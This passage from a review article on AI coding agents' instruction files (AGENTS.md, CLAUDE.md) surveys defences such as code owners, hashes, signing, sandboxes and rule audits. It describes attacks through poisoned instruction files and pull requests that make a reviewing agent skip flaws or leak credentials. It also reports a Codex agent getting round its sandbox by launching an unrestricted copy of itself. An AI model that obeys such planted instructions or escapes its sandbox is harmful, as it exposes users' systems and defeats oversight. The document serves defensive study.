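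Affected users are easier to count when software passes through a central service. On October 29, 2026, someone published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where it remained for about 11 hours. Its code ran as soon as the extension loaded and sent details of the machine to the attacker. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that Cursor could identify the affected versions and say that at most 5,000 users had received them. The attack involved no instruction file. Nobody keeps comparable records for text files, which people copy between projects and download from anywhere.

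### Where the cases depart from the experiments

In the experiments, researchers put the poisoned file where the agent would load it. In the reported attacks, getting it there was the attacker's main problem, and attackers solved it in ways the researchers hadn't tested. GitInject assumed that the file would arrive in a stranger's pull request, but the Miasma attacker could push commits directly, without a reviewer's approval. The Downloads folder isn't a repository, so no commit history showed when the file had arrived or who had written it.

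The attackers' text was also plainer than some researchers expected. Pillar Security's 2025 demonstration relied on invisible characters, but anyone could have read the AGENTS.md in Downloads. It was disguised as routine setup, much like Miasma's commit title. To spot the problem, a reader would have had to reach the end of a long, dull document and wonder why general engineering guidelines required one particular package.

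AIShellJack also let agents run every command without asking, so its success rates looked like a worst case. Forever Security's Codex tests started with the sandbox on, but the attack still worked more than 90% of the time because the agent could start a copy of itself without a sandbox.

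## Ownership, review and signing: proposals for controlling who writes the files

In the reported attacks, agents loaded text that nobody responsible for the project had approved. Teams and vendors can require approval before text enters a project, restrict which files an agent loads, ask for proof of who vouched for a file, or limit what the agent can do whatever it has read. Most of these controls come from ordinary software security, and researchers have tested only a few of them on instruction files.

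### How much review the files get now

Of the 2,870 pull requests that Yang and colleagues examined, 1,200 (41.8%) received a comment on the instruction file, and only 792 (27.6%) received one that raised a point about its content. In another 949, reviewers commented only on other parts of the pull request. The sample includes only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author and leaves out changes that developers committed directly. The share of all instruction file changes that receive a comment on their content is therefore probably lower than 27.6%.

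In 67.1% of the pull requests, the author only added text, often a whole new file, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare it with. The name on a commit doesn't always show who chose the words, since about a quarter of the commits that Zarzycki counted carry an agent's mark. In 148 pull requests in Yang and colleagues' sample, an AI wrote the change and was also the only reviewer.

Human reviewers most often pointed out that something was missing (24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for AI reviewers). AI reviewers most often commented on spelling and formatting (19.0%, compared with 2.8% for humans). Security came up in under 2% of comments from either group. Only 78 comments in the whole sample raised stale content, and nearly all came from human reviewers.

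Yang and colleagues then had three AI reviewers examine 446 of the pull requests with the full repository available. People had made 1,912 valid points about these changes. OpenCode raised 3.9% of those points, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%, and together they raised 6.9%. None of the AI reviewers flagged any of the 38 references to things that had never existed.

Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can't replace human reviewers for these files. The scores probably understate how useful the AI reviews were, because an AI comment got no credit if it raised a different but equally real problem. A second human wouldn't have repeated all the first one's points either. The models were also older than today's best. But individual tools recovered 20 to 32% of human concerns on a benchmark for ordinary code that Yang and colleagues cite, so instruction files do seem harder to review.

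### Code owners and required approval

GitHub lets a project assign files to people or teams in a file called CODEOWNERS. A company called "shop" could protect its instruction files like this:

```
# .github/CODEOWNERS
**/AGENTS.md   @shop/agent-rules
**/CLAUDE.md   @shop/agent-rules
/.claude/      @shop/agent-rules
/.github/      @shop/agent-rules
```

When someone opens a pull request that changes one of these files, GitHub requests a review from the agent-rules team. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the author can still merge without the team's approval unless an administrator makes it mandatory. If approval is mandatory, one team member's is enough. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that would receive the change, so contributors can't make themselves owners in the same pull request. The last line of the example protects CODEOWNERS. Without that line, someone could remove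 the owner in one pull request and change the instructions in the next.

GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a stricter option, in which an administrator can require a set number of approvals from a particular team for chosen files across a whole organisation.

GitHub projects use both features, but the repository surveys don't report how many apply them to instruction files. Required approval would help with reviewers who read the code but skip the instructions, because it makes a particular person responsible for the instruction file. That person may still not read it carefully. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 18.9% of human comments were bare approvals such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

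The delay from mandatory approval may be small, because these files change rarely and by only a few lines. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that 58% of agent configuration files had only one commit. After adjusting for age, the files changed about 0.4 times a month, compared with 0.6 for the files that set up automated workflows in the same repositories. At that rate, an owner would have one change to read about every ten weeks. Chakrabarti found a net growth of 4.7 rules per commit, which suggests that reading a change would usually take a few minutes.

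This reply works better for quiet projects than for busy ones. The adopters in Zarzycki's census averaged about 18 commits each to their instruction files, and most had adopted the files within the previous ten months, so an owner might have to review two changes a month.

The number of lines also understates the delay. About two thirds of the pull requests that change instruction files also change other files, and all of that work has to wait for the owner. A team could require a separate pull request for instructions, but then developers could no longer correct a path in the same commit that moves the code, which is how Ghimire and Damian found most corrections are made.

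Many projects also have nobody else who could approve a change. Most instruction files have a single editor, who would be the natural owner, and GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. Required approval therefore suits teams in which at least two people understand the file.

### Showing hidden text and flagging changed files

Reviewers can only judge the text they can see. GitHub warns about hidden characters in a file and recommends opening it in an editor that displays them. The warning appears only on github.com, so it doesn't help with files that arrive some other way.

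GitHub's warning also misses visible characters that look like others. A Cyrillic "а" in a web address looks like a Latin "a" but leads to a different site. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, wrote in *Detecting malicious Unicode* (2025) that the warning "doesn't help us here", in reply to a reader who had mentioned it. The curl project added its own automatic check for such characters.

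A hash baseline detects any change to the instruction files. A program computes and stores a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file does. On later runs, it flags files that are new or whose hash has changed.

Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a scan used by a small firm that runs an agent on a schedule with real credentials. The firm built the scan in October. According to the firm, the security company JFrog reported that same week that 42 repositories had been seeded with malicious AGENTS.md files. The scan covers 116 instruction and settings files in 43 repositories. It searches new and changed files for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads code and immediately runs it, or an order to ignore previous instructions.

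The scan caught all ten malicious files that Workloft wrote to test it, and wrongly flagged three of the 116 real files. The perfect score is weak evidence that it would catch real attacks, because the same people wrote both the patterns and the test files. Workloft acknowledges that an attack in ordinary prose could get through, and the AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder was largely ordinary prose. The first scan also accepts all existing files as the baseline, including any that were already poisoned.

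Attackers can adapt to more sophisticated detectors too. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) summarises tests of six such detectors. The detectors' developers had reported that at most about 12% of attacks got through, but attackers who adjusted their text to the detector succeeded at least 78% of the time. The hash comparison is therefore the more dependable half of Workloft's scan, provided a person reads every flagged change.

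Madatha proposes using hashes to check instructions that a team copies from elsewhere. In one study, about one in ten configuration files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. Madatha's program, Rel(AI)Build, records the hash of each approved definition in a lockfile, a list of exact versions, and blocks the installation of anything that doesn't match. It caught the violations that Madatha introduced deliberately, but no study has tested whether it helps development teams.

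### Trusting a folder or a branch

Some controls take effect when the agent loads the file. Codex's check for trusted folders, for example, could stop a file in a folder the user has never worked in. But the user approves the folder rather than the text, so an AGENTS.md added to a trusted folder later loads without another prompt. The program could store a hash of the file and ask for approval again when the file changes, but this would add prompts. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that people who face many approval prompts end up accepting them all without reading.

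A pipeline that reviews pull requests automatically has nobody to ask, so the agent can load its instructions only from the protected branch, the shared version of the project that outsiders can't change directly. The agent still reads the contributor's changes, but treats them as material to review.

Anthropic has built part of this into Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub pipelines. A contributor could submit a settings file that made the action run the contributor's own program, according to *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities. Since version 1.0.74, the action replaces the .claude folder and the .mcp.json file with the copies from the protected branch before Claude Code starts. Projects that had pinned the action to an older version had to update it themselves, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026).

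The database entry doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, the file that carried the attacks in GitInject. Anthropic's *Security* page for the action advises projects to put the protected branch in the main folder and the contributor's version in a subfolder, so that the contributor's CLAUDE.md doesn't load at startup. But Claude Code also loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the model opens a file there, so the contributor's instructions might still load during the review.

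GitHub has moved Copilot in the opposite direction. Until July 2026, Copilot's code review read its instructions from the branch that would receive the change. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026), it now reads instructions, including AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, from the branch under review. Developers can therefore test new instructions before merging them, but contributors can also write instructions for the agent that reviews their work.

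At the same time, GitHub turned on a firewall for these reviews, which makes it harder to send stolen data out but doesn't stop Copilot from following an instruction to overlook a flaw. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot only comments by default, but a project can allow it to approve pull requests. A project that accepts work from strangers should be cautious about allowing this. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test Copilot, so it isn't known how often such an attack would work.

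They did test cruder ways of keeping out strangers' instructions, using nine attacks and five ordinary reviews. Deleting all Markdown files from the submitted version stopped six of the attacks but kept one of the ordinary reviews from working properly. Reviewing only pull requests from people on a trusted list stopped all nine, but new contributors got no automatic review. Loading instructions from the protected branch should disrupt reviews less than either method, because the project's own files remain available.

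### What a signature establishes

A signer creates a digital signature by combining the text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the text and whether it has changed since.

Git supports signed commits, and GitHub marks valid ones as verified. Anthropic's *Security* page states that Claude's commits in GitHub pipelines are unsigned by default. A project can sign them through GitHub, which attributes the signature to the Claude app, or with a key from someone's account. Commits signed with that key appear under the account owner's name even though Claude made them, so a verified commit doesn't prove that a person wrote or read the text.

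An attestation can record more than a commit signature. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the standard form, which comes from a project called in-toto. A signed statement names a subject, usually by its hash, and makes a claim of a stated type about it. For an instruction file, it might look like this invented example:

```
subject:   AGENTS.md, SHA-256 hash 3f9a...
type:      instruction review
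claim:     drafted by a coding agent, approved on January 12
signer:    dana@shop.example
```

Signing used to require guarding a private key for years, but Sigstore, a widely used signing service, avoids this. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and then signs. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the account's owner could notice a signature made by someone else using the account. However, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it.

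Suppose Dana has signed an AGENTS.md containing the line "Use print() for progress messages", which matched the code in January. In March, a colleague switches the project to logging but doesn't update the file. Dana's signature remains valid because the text hasn't changed. If the colleague corrects the line, the signature no longer matches, and an agent that accepts only signed files will reject the file until someone signs it again. A strict signing rule therefore makes it slightly easier to leave a stale line than to fix it.

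A signature doesn't show that the text is safe either. Dana might have approved a long file without reading a malicious section near the end. Metere makes the same point about signed skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that agents load for particular tasks. A signature shows that someone endorsed the package, but the package may not behave as described.

### Proposals for signing instructions and skills

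Anthropic and OpenAI each describe how their agent loads instruction files, and neither description includes a signature check. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, found that agents also install skills without signatures or permission lists. Most proposals for signing concern skills, which people often download from strangers. AGENTS.md usually comes with the project, and the project's commit history already gives some record of where the file came from.

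Metere's proposal is the most detailed. Each skill comes with a signed list of the actions it needs, such as deleting files or contacting a certain website, and one of four levels of verification:

- **Unverified:** nobody has examined the skill, so a person must approve every action that the program can't undo.
- **Declared:** a trusted signer has read the skill and vouches for its list of actions, which then no longer need approval.
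- **Tested:** the skill has also passed a series of simulated attacks.
- **Formal:** a program has checked a mathematical proof that the skill stays within its list. Metere calls this level aspirational.

The agent can't raise a skill's level or edit the skill during a session without approval, and an edited skill needs a new check. Each signed version carries a number, so nobody can replace a new version with an old one that still has a valid signature. The numbering would help against outdated copies as well as attacks. Metere has published a working open-source program but only sketches how to test the scheme, which doesn't address attackers who have stolen a signing key.

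*WebAgents* (2026) describes a prototype that signs packages containing Markdown skills. It treats a package as "a signed program, not a capability grant", so a valid signature doesn't give the package access to the user's accounts or tools. This separation is sensible because a trusted author's mistake could otherwise do as much harm as an attack.

The other proposals are further from use. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) would put a hash of an agent's skills in its certificate, so that the agent loses access if the skills change. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) sketches how skill authors could publish a signed attestation and proofs alongside each skill. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a signing service like Sigstore only as future work. None of these proposals reports a trial in which ordinary developers had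 to decide whose signatures to accept.

Checking signatures on files would also leave attackers other ways to give an agent false instructions. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, agents resume saved sessions without checking whether anyone has altered the record. Someone who can edit that record can insert a false user message, even if every instruction file has a valid signature.

### Limits that hold whatever the file says

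A team can also limit what the agent can do, on the assumption that a bad instruction will eventually get through. It can run the agent in a sandbox or set deny rules, which block particular commands before they run. These limits apply however persuasive the instruction is, because they don't depend on the model's judgement.

Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, measured how many written security rules developers could replace with such controls. A program collected 4,661 passages with words like "never" and "must" from 481 public CLAUDE.md files. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and matched 16.6% of those to one of Claude Code's built-in controls. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages. Under the strictest standard, which requires the control to cover the whole rule, only an estimated 4.4% of the security rules had a match.

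| Rule in CLAUDE.md | Built-in control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run rails credentials | yes | a deny rule blocks that command |
| Commit and push only when asked | yes | the program can ask for approval each time |
| Never commit secrets or tokens | no | the controls don't read what is in a commit |
| Never merge to main, only the user does that | no | a deny rule can't tell when the user wants the merge |

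The strict figure leaves out 95.6% of the rules, but developers may still be able to enforce some of them. Yan rejects a control if it would also block many safe actions, but a team might accept that. It could deny every merge by the agent, for example, and have people do the merging. Yan also excludes hooks, which can scan a commit for passwords but require someone to write code. The search found only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of 50 files. Also, 58% of the repositories had no stars, so larger projects may have different rules.

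Claude Code doesn't show whether anything enforces a rule in CLAUDE.md. Readers can't tell from the wording either, since rules with "never" and rules with "do not" were about equally likely to have a matching control. Yan suggests that agent programs show next to each rule whether a control enforces it.

The settings can be misleading. Yan notes that a list of allowed websites in Claude Code's sandbox blocks nothing by itself. The developer must also turn on a strict mode, unless the organisation's own settings enforce the list.

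A language model can write checks for rules that have no built-in control, but someone has to review those checks. In a spot check, *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that about three in ten of the generated checks it had accepted did not implement their rule correctly.

Restricting an agent's tools also can't protect its judgement. Isbarov and colleagues took away the tools that the reviewing agent didn't need, which stopped the credential thefts but not the four attacks that made it overlook a flaw. Those attacks worked by making the agent leave something out of its review, so there was no command to block. Sandboxes can also have gaps, and Codex got through one by starting an unrestricted copy of itself.

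### Which control stops which kind of bad line

The table compares the controls on six ways a bad line can reach an agent. The entries are based on how each control works, except those from the experiments by Isbarov and colleagues on pull requests.

| Control | Hostile pull request | Poisoned template | File outside any repository | Stolen maintainer account | Block inserted by a tool | Honest line that became false |
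|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required approval by a code owner | if the owner notices | if the owner notices | no | if a second person must approve | if the owner notices | no |
| Display of hidden characters | hidden text only | hidden text only | no | hidden text only | no | no |
| Folder trust prompt | no | no | if the folder is new to the user | no | no | no |
| Loading from the protected branch | until someone merges it | until someone merges it | no | no | until someone merges it | no |
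| Hash baseline | flags it | flags it, unless it was there first | if the scan covers the folder | flags it | flags it | no |
| Signed commits | no | no | no | if the thief can't use or add a key | no | no |
| Attestation checked before loading | yes | unless someone trusted signs it | yes | if the thief can't sign | until someone signs it | no |
| Sandbox and denied commands | limits the damage | limits the damage | limits the damage | limits the damage | limits the damage | no |

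Required approval protects the project once the pull request is merged, but not an agent that reviews the pull request before then. A team that uses automatic review therefore also needs to have the agent load its instructions from the protected branch. Required approval also fails against a stolen account with administrator rights, because the thief can turn the requirement off.

Signed commits offer little protection for instruction files because a malicious commit can often carry a valid signature. A stranger can sign one under their own name, and a developer can unknowingly sign malicious instructions copied from a template. An attacker who controls a maintainer's account may be able to register a new signing key.

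Attestations look strongest, but only if the agent refuses every file without one. Almost no existing instruction file has an attestation, so a vendor that introduced this rule would disable nearly all of them at once. A warning would be more realistic, but developers who saw it in every project would soon stop reading it. The AGENTS.md in Downloads is the hardest case for today's controls because it had no reviewer, branch or commit. A sandbox that the agent can't switch off would be the best protection against it.

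The blocks that tools insert are usually harmless, so the aim is to make sure someone reads them. A code owner or a hash baseline can do that, provided the tool's changes aren't approved automatically.

None of these controls would detect a line that was true when written but became false because the code changed and the file stayed the same. Reviews and hashes apply only when someone changes the file. A code owner could reread it from time to time, but GitHub requests a review only when a pull request changes it.

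## Audits, recorded reasons and expiry dates: proposals for retiring old rules

Someone therefore has to decide which old rules the project no longer needs and retire them. If nobody recorded why a rule is there, that decision requires an experiment. Chakrabarti points out that testing each rule separately can mislead when two of them do the same job, and that a complete check would cover all 2^n combinations of n rules.

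The doubling applies to finding the smallest file that works, which is more than most teams need. A team that only wants a shorter file that works as well as the old one can test rules one at a time, removing each unneeded rule before testing the next. A file with 39 rules then takes 39 tests. If two rules do the same job, the first will be gone by the time the second is tested, so the test will show that the second is needed. Getting reliable results is harder, because the tests must include a situation in which each rule matters, and agents' results vary from run to run. Writing down the reason for a rule when it is new takes much less work.

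### Chakrabarti's experiment with comments

To find out whether recorded reasons help, Chakrabarti needed tasks with a known short list of sufficient instructions. They came from IFEval, a benchmark of writing requests whose requirements a program can check, such as "use no commas". Each request became a small test world that worked as follows:

1. A language model rewrote the request as a vague goal, such as drafting a product announcement. The exact requirements stayed hidden.
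2. In each round, one model (the executor) did the task with the current list of instructions.
3. A program checked two of the hidden requirements and described any failure only vaguely, for instance that the number of sentences was wrong.
4. Another model (the maintainer) added or deleted instructions. It remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so its only record was whatever comments stood beside the instructions.

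The executor never saw the comments. Each comment used a fixed form that recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, the result that would disprove the guess, and the guesses already ruled out. The main comparison covered 184 worlds over 51 rounds, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. Excess size is the percentage by which the final list exceeds IFEval's original instructions.

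| Comments the maintainer could read | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Earlier maintainers' reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Comments that gave reasons eliminated nearly all the excess without lowering the success rate, but they didn't improve the executor's work. The lists were tiny, so the 211.3% amounts to about four extra lines. The original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements, so neither group of maintainers learned most of what the tasks demanded.

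### What irrelevant comments did

Chakrabarti used irrelevant comments to test whether the reasons themselves made the difference, and the results are less clear than the paper's summary suggests. In the long run shown above, generic comments helped little and, given the wide uncertainty, may not have helped at all. In a shorter experiment with 64 worlds and 15 rounds, maintainers who read comments from other worlds ended with no excess in their lists (−0.2%), compared with 12.7% for those who read the right comments and 56.0% for those who had none. These figures use a slightly stricter minimum than the table.

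So a short list doesn't prove the maintainer understood its rules. The maintainers with the wrong comments also met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements than those with the right ones, probably because they deleted instructions they needed. Any detailed comment may make a model more willing to delete rules, but only a relevant one helps it choose which.

In the same experiment, one group of maintainers wrote comments that no later maintainer saw. Their lists had an excess of 35.9%, so nearly half the benefit seems to come from having to state a reason. A team that asks for a reason with every new rule might get fewer unnecessary rules even if nobody rereads the reasons.

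The form of the comments mattered too. When Chakrabarti replaced the fixed fields with a free narrative, the excess was 83.6%, almost the same as the 84.1% without comments. Chakrabarti ran this test only once, but it suggests that a useful comment records both what someone was trying to do and what would show the rule to be wrong.

Stronger models accumulated more excess. With Claude Opus 5 as the maintainer, the excess after 15 rounds was 572% without comments and about 220% with them. The 1.4% figure therefore applies only to one fairly weak model in small worlds where the requirements never changed.

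Chakrabarti asks developers of coding agents to add a comment syntax, and Claude Code already has something close to one. According to Anthropic, it strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md at launch, but the model can still see them when it opens the file to edit it. The reasons are therefore visible to an agent pruning the file but not to one doing ordinary work. This arrangement worked best in the experiment. When executors could also read the comments, the lists ended about 29 percentage points larger and met no more of the requirements.

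### A small test on real instruction files

Most existing files have no recorded reasons, so Chakrabarti also tested whether a model could reconstruct them, using 11 real instruction files that their maintainers had later rewritten. One model read the commit history up to the rewrite and wrote a comment for every rule. Another model then pruned the old file, once with these comments and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 37 tasks from the projects' later history with each pruned version. Two other models judged how many rules in the maintainers' rewritten file its answers followed.

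| Version of the file | Average number of rules | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement that Chakrabarti reports is the relative difference between the last version and the maintainers' rewrite. Compared with leaving the file alone, the gain is 2.1 percentage points. Oddly, removing 6% of the rules without comments did as much harm as the maintainers' removal of 75%. With 11 files and one pruning of each, chance could explain a lot of this, and nobody ran the code that the executor wrote. The safest conclusion is that a model with reconstructed reasons can cut about a sixth of a long file without obvious damage.

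Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve every deletion and that safety rules be exempt from automatic pruning. A model can remove a rule that existed for a real reason, and the test worlds contained no rules that matter only once a year.

### Six weeks in one repository

In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed a single repository in daily use from September 4 to October 15, 2026. It held the author's own notes and scripts for job applications, language study and deadlines, rather than a software project. Three agent programs worked on it under one AGENTS.md. After each mistake that could happen again, the author recorded the failure and its fix, which was often a new written rule or an automatic check.

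Of the 118 failures in the record, the largest group was 48 stale statements found anywhere in the repository's documents, not only in its instruction files. Two audits on October 14 found 35 of those 48, so the share depends heavily on how hard someone looked. Of the other 83 failures, 13 were stale documentation.

A size limit on one file can save space in the prompt, but it doesn't retire rules. AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks, until Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set a limit that an automatic check enforced. The file shrank to 1,435 words by the end of the study, but the rules mostly moved into other files that agents load on demand. The text across all these files peaked at 17,366 words. A manual clean-up cut it to 11,877, but three weeks later it was back above 15,000.

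### How much an audit by a language model finds

A language model with read-only access compared the repository's documents with its files and history once a month. To measure how much this audit misses, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the repository to a state with 47 known stale statements, planted 20 more errors, and ran the audit three times with each of three models.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best and found 49.6% of the real stale statements in an average run. Its three runs together found 64%, but would have found about 87% if each had missed statements at random. All nine runs, across the three models, missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of each run's findings were correct, so the reports were worth reading, though incomplete.

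The audits were good at finding statements that another file contradicted, such as two different times for a scheduled job. They usually missed planted errors in descriptions of what a script does, and they found only two of the five real stale statements that could be detected only from the commit history. Audits may find fewer than half of new errors, because an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47, so those 22 were known to be of a kind that models can find.

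Claude Code users can run a similar audit with the command /doctor prompt-audit. According to Anthropic, it looks for missing files and commands, contradictions between files, and instructions written for older models. It proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees. The documentation gives no figure for how much the command misses, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's result is a reason not to treat a clean report as proof that a file is current.

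### Replaying old failures without their fixes

A rule can also become unnecessary because a newer model no longer makes the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this on five past failures by restoring the repository to its state just before each fix and giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task again. The model attempted each task three times without the fix and three times with it.

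| Past failure | Fix | Failed without the fix | Failed with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outdated counts in other documents | automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later note had reversed | written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Put a forbidden dash in a cover letter | automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped unsaved notes with a Git command | command blocker | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
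| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | written rule | refused the task | refused the task |

The old failure didn't return in three of the four tasks the agent carried out, but only one of these three is good evidence against a written rule. In the cover letter test, AGENTS.md prohibited the dash in both versions, which differed only in whether the automatic check was present. In the Git test, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so it never triggered the blocker.

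Three runs also can't show that a failure is gone. A mistake that an agent still makes in half of all sessions would not appear in any of three runs one time in eight. A team would need 59 clean runs to be reasonably confident that the agent makes a given mistake in fewer than one session out of 20. The runs are quick and cheap, since all 30 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Most of the work is building a realistic situation for each rule, and the reconstructed task may lack whatever triggered the original mistake. Some of the original failures also came from models other than the one in the replay.

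*Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) is a tool for Claude Code that runs this kind of test on tasks saved from a developer's own sessions. Once a month, or after a change of model, it can test the rules one at a time, running the tasks three times with the rule and three times without it. It deletes a rule only if the agent loaded it during the test and removing it did not measurably worsen the results. Cortex keeps rules that never loaded, because a rule for a rare emergency would look useless in tests where that emergency didn't occur.

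In Giampieri's main test, a set of four rules and skills raised Claude Haiku 4.5's pass rate on new tasks by 66.7 percentage points. The same set added only 5.6 points for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, and Cortex marked two of the four as removable. That supports reviewing rules after a model upgrade. But Cortex is unreliable. It gave the expected verdict on only two of four planted examples, and it once kept a useless skill because two tasks happened to fail more often without it. It tests separate rule files and skills, but not CLAUDE.md itself.

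Judging rules by task results undervalues rules that serve other purposes. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a program that evolved its own rules reached a pass rate of 46% on one benchmark, compared with 31% for rules that people had written. But a rule against logging customers' addresses doesn't help an agent pass a programming test, so its value wouldn't show up in the pass rate.

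### Checks that run with every change

Many teams use continuous integration, in which a server tests each proposed change automatically. The same server can check the instruction file. For example, it could run Treude and Baltes's two-snapshot checker to flag names that have disappeared from the code. The checker should run on changes to the code as well as to the file, since a line usually goes out of date when someone edits something other than the file.

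One tool of this kind, agents-lint, scores each file out of 100, subtracting the same 15 points for every error, and can block a change if the score is too low. A file whose only error is a wrong test command would score 85, which the tool labels "still reliable", although agents nearly always ran the wrong test command in pyflow. A team would do better to block a change for certain errors, whatever the score.

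freeCodeCamp's *how to manage context files in your codebase* removes one source of contradictions by generating CLAUDE.md and Copilot's file from AGENTS.md. A developer then has only one text to correct.

Each check catches only the kind of stale statement it was written to find. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, a new kind turned up within one to nine days of each new check. *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) describes a more general method, which links each statement to the passage of code it refers to. When the passage changes, the program flags the statement for review. It flagged all 50 statements affected by deliberate changes to real projects, and flagged nothing for 17 unrelated changes in the same files. The plain Markdown version inevitably flagged none, because plain text has no link to the code. A flag means only that the code has changed, so someone still has to decide whether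 the statement is wrong.

Xu and Wu suggest leaving part of this work to the model. Besides their sentence giving the code precedence, they ask model developers to train models to check descriptions of the code against the code itself.

### Turning rules into executable tests

*ContextCov* describes the largest test of replacing prose instructions with checks. A language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each of 12 Python projects from its existing documentation. The paper's program then turned the rules in those files into 788 checks. Some blocked forbidden commands, and others examined the finished code. GPT-5.2 then worked on 300 tasks under three conditions.

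| What the agent received | Solutions without a violation | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| AGENTS.md and criticism from another model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| AGENTS.md and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The method partly explains the rise from 67.0% to 88.3%, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and scored the result. When people examined 384 of the violations that the checks had reported in existing code, they agreed with 83%, so about one report in six was mistaken. The number of solved tasks, a more independent measure, rose slightly. The average task took about 29% longer.

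All the rules in this experiment were current. Enforcing an outdated rule with a check could do more harm than stating it in prose. *ContextCov* interprets unclear rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks the competing tools npm, yarn and bun everywhere. If the team has since moved to npm, the check stops the agent from using it.

But a check also makes an old rule hard to overlook. A wrong sentence in AGENTS.md can sit for months, while a check that blocks the team's normal command will soon annoy someone enough to correct it. That depends on a person seeing the message, and an agent working alone may install pnpm and carry on. The paper suggests that the agent could propose a correction to the file, but no agent did so in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiment.

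### Advice to prune, and when to do it

Vendors that once encouraged developers to write more instructions now also tell them to delete some. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. It recommends keeping CLAUDE.md short and using it mainly for surprises the model couldn't work out from the code.

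The result shows that much of Anthropic's general advice to its models had become unnecessary. It applies less to a project's own file, which contains facts that no model could have learned in training. An unchanged test score is also weak evidence that the deleted text did nothing, since even whole instruction files rarely changed the success rate in the controlled experiments.

Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) gives a more detailed procedure. For each line, the maintainer decides whether to keep it, remove it, move it to a narrower file or check whether it is still true. Microsoft suggests doing this after adopting a much stronger model, changing the build system or reorganising the project, and whenever agents keep ignoring or misapplying the file. The maintainer then tries the shorter file on ordinary tasks and adds back only what the agent turns out to need. Microsoft also recommends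 removing a temporary workaround in the same pull request that fixes the underlying problem. That is probably the best time, because the person making the fix knows why the workaround existed.

Shanto and colleagues propose reviewing an instruction file after an agent's mistake, provided someone first establishes that the instructions contributed to it, and after a change to the project's commands, folders, dependencies or interfaces. They also propose checking the file's commands, paths and contacts regularly. The file itself would list these occasions for review and name the people responsible. They didn't test this maintenance protocol, and they state that their data don't show how often the regular check should take place.

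A project can also make the review part of something developers already do. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* requires anyone who adds a line to look for outdated or redundant lines around it. This goes against a habit that Cai and colleagues found in their survey, where people respond to an AI's mistake by adding a new rule. The requirement doesn't help with a file that nobody adds to.

### Expiry dates and review dates

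All of these reviews depend on someone remembering to do them, and a date on each rule would serve as a reminder. mcp.directory's *Keep CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md from lying to your agent* repeats a suggestion from a developers' forum to give every rule a date and a one-line reason and, once a month, to delete the rules whose reasons no longer hold. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi proposes recording the model version that made each rule necessary and a date for retesting the rule.

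Expiry dates for rules are still only a proposal. Claude Code ignores a date in the header of a rules file, and nobody seems to have published a trial of expiry dates in instruction files, so the case for them has to rest on reasoning about how they would work.

A rule with an expiry date stops applying on that day unless someone renews it, while a review date triggers a warning but leaves the rule in force. The advantage of expiry is that forgotten rules disappear without any work. This reverses the usual default, where a rule stays until someone removes it. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from users' corrections, follows the usual default and removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

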